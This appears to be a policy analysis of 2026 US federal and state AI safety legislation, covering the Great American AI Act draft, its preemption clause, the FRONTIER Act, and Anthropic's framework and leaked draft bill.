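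Finally, ARI wanted federal experts to have emergency powers, and the export-control order of June 2026 later exposed the lack of them. The July proposal doesn't even have an equivalent of SB 53's 24-hour reporting rule for imminent danger.

ARI's argument was about what Congress should demand before it preempts state laws on the subject. It does not make the July proposal harmful as a federal minimum that states could exceed.

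### The Great American AI Act

The White House wanted that kind of federal preemption but offered much less in return. According to CSIS, President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pass a light-touch national law that would displace existing and future state AI laws.

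On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft to get comments before introducing a bill. Obernolte had supported the 2025 freeze on state laws. Trahan favoured more oversight, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to back the bill.

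Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the duties the draft would place on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in the states. They would have to publish safety frameworks covering their danger thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights, their response to incidents, and the risks of using their models internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. A company that broke the rules for 30 days could owe $30 million, which is 30 times California's maximum for a single violation and 6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

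Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives a fuller account of the safety provisions. Charlie Bullock works at LawAI and studies AI risks to national security. Much of the draft's transparency section copies SB 53 almost word for word. The larger additions concern who would run the system:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, would leave the standards agency NIST, receive $100 million a year and become something close to a regulator.
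- CAISI would license independent auditors and could revoke a licence. It would write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and funding, and on the minimum content of an audit.
- The auditors would regularly judge whether a company's efforts to reduce risk were adequate, and also whether it had followed its own framework.
- The Commerce Department could set a "minimum quality" for safety frameworks and for the documents published with each model.

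The draft therefore combines the two kinds of check that Illinois and Anthropic's June 2026 framework keep separate. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the audits would happen twice a year.

Bullock gives two examples of why these powers matter. In Illinois, no agency has explicit power to define a competent audit, so he expects auditors to compete by being as little trouble as possible to the companies that pay them. In California, Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. A federal agency with the power to set minimum standards could deal with both problems.

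Bullock also found two serious weaknesses. The draft protects a whistleblower who reports a violation of federal law, but not one who reports a grave danger that breaks no law. And if an auditor finds a company's safeguards inadequate, the draft doesn't clearly require the company to improve them, though CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. Trahan's office indicated that it might fix both weaknesses.

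### How much state law the draft would displace

For three years, the draft would override any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempts generally applicable laws, such as ordinary consumer protection, and "post-deployment activities". According to a document from Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards that replaced them. The document also lists a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking.

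Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he thought a national standard should protect people at least as well as the state laws it preempts, and that this one did less than the states on child safety and consumer protection.

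Whether they are right depends largely on the meaning of "specifically regulating". Some commentators think the phrase would cover only the three frontier safety laws and later ones like them. Bullock uses the term one-to-one preemption for an exchange in which Congress replaces the states' rules on audits, transparency and incidents with stronger federal ones. He would consider it "a very reasonable compromise".

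Bullock doubts that courts would read the clause so narrowly. No existing preemption law contains the phrase, so judges would have to compare it with other wordings. It is narrower than "relating to", which would cover any state law with a connection to AI, but broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of the federal law on spam email. That law displaces a state law only if the state law's text explicitly covers the forbidden subject. He expects judges to ask what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court rejected California's ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which the state had no power to do.

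The draft's definition of "development" makes this reading more important, because it covers evaluating a model and deciding before release whether it meets the safety thresholds for deployment, as well as training and fine-tuning it. A state that revived New York's abandoned ban on releasing unreasonably risky models would be regulating that decision, so the draft would very probably block the ban until the three years were up.

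Bullock thinks the clause would also almost certainly displace Colorado's replacement for its law on algorithmic bias and a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might displace state rules on children's chatbots, such as Idaho's, if companies could comply with them only by training their models differently.

He worries most about laws that states haven't passed yet. As models improve and the dangers become harder to deny, he expects state legislatures to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically impossible in 2026. He considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety published so far, but "net-negative as written".

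### Why it might still be worth passing

The opposing argument is that the federal government's capacity to regulate AI matters more than the state rules a federal law would replace. Bullock himself presents much of this argument, crediting the commentator Anton Leicht. If AI becomes a serious national security problem within the next few years, the federal government will have to handle it, and it can't build a competent regulator in a few months. Trahan's document also argues that these standards "can be better implemented at the federal level". Even if the Commerce Department neglected its new powers at first, a later administration could use them.

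The case for the federal draft is strong on audits and minimum standards, because the draft goes further than any state law. The clearest loss is in whistleblower protection. The California and Illinois laws protect employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. If "federalizing" those laws includes this protection, employees would lose it and get nothing equivalent.

The larger disagreement is about how long the clause would last. It would expire after three years, so it could lock in a 2026 framework indefinitely, as Bullock fears, only if Congress renewed it or state lawmakers lost momentum. But three years is a long time in this field, since by Anthropic's account the case for requiring only disclosure held for less than a year.

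The sponsors have since moved from the June draft to a stand-alone bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on 23 July in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The new bill leaves out most of the wider package, which had included sections on schools and labour market data. The bill's requirements vary with the size of the developer, and its purpose is to set uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

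The FRONTIER Act also seems to displace less state law. Hashim describes it as preempting state laws that seek to govern "frontier AI", such as SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, while exempting laws on child safety and other subjects. That is close to the one-to-one exchange Bullock wanted.

The FRONTIER Act is not yet law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One measure in the report would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, which matches the FRONTIER Act. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

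### Anthropic's condition for preemption

Anthropic moved away from its July 2025 position in steps, endorsing SB 53, then Illinois's SB 315, and then taking the stricter side in Massachusetts. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* described a state Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, three times as often as the Illinois audit, to directly assess the catastrophic risks of their models. An earlier Massachusetts bill in the CSIS comparison, S. 2630, would only have required developers to disclose whether they used outside auditors.

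Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reported that Massachusetts legislators wanted the strictest state safeguards in the country and were still considering the rules at the end of October. Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, found that the money went to candidates and political committees in the state. Donations by individual employees are weak evidence of a company strategy.

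In June 2026 Anthropic put a condition on preemption for the first time. Its framework says Congress should not displace state law unless it enacts a "rigorous federal regime" at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, Congress should displace state law only on functions it has expressly taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing or the licensing of evaluators. Courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states and should not find preemption by implication.

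This answers the question that the July 2025 documents left open, and it sets a high standard. The framework covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, even if their revenue is low. It is less clear whether the "strongest measures" include the power to block a dangerous model, because Anthropic proposed that power only tentatively. If they do, no bill then before Congress would have qualified, since Anthropic said this power went beyond existing proposals there.

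In the post introducing the framework, Anthropic said transparency was no longer enough because of "the rapid pace of acceleration". Its main example was Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also said that dealing with AI risks "cannot wait for action in Washington", which is consistent with backing stricter state bills in the meantime.

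Faster progress is a good reason to want stronger rules sooner. But it doesn't explain as well why the 2025 plan had no outside checks, since Anthropic was already forecasting rapid progress at the time.

### The draft bill that leaked

Four months after the framework, Politico published the confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) relayed the story on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reported that Anthropic had been lobbying federal and state lawmakers for the June framework, and quoted a company spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" it.

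The draft would displace state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, as Stanciuc reported, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. It would override the safety laws Anthropic had endorsed in California and Illinois, and probably the Massachusetts proposal. Supporting state laws until a national one replaces them is a coherent position, and Anthropic had held it since 2025. But Anthropic's own June standard requires the national law to be at least as strong as the framework.

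The leaked draft doesn't seem to meet that standard. The framework suggested developing standards for evaluators and exploring a licensing system, but the draft has evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, and it bars the department from ever setting standards for them. The framework would let an agency act on a "significant" risk of catastrophe or a skipped evaluation. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

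The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court of that, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to stop a model than it is under existing law.

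Critics offered two explanations for the gap between the framework and the draft. Hashim thought the draft read as if Anthropic's business interests had prevailed over its safety concerns. He also thought the company was trying to protect itself after a "capricious" government had targeted it. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly concluded that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

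The self-protection reading fits the text well, since the draft would have ruled out an order like the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June. That was a reasonable aim, but the draft also blocked state laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, argued that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least be able to change over time. Hashim thought the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research were better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

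Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded within days that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. In November, Amodei (2026) published proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them. He wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.
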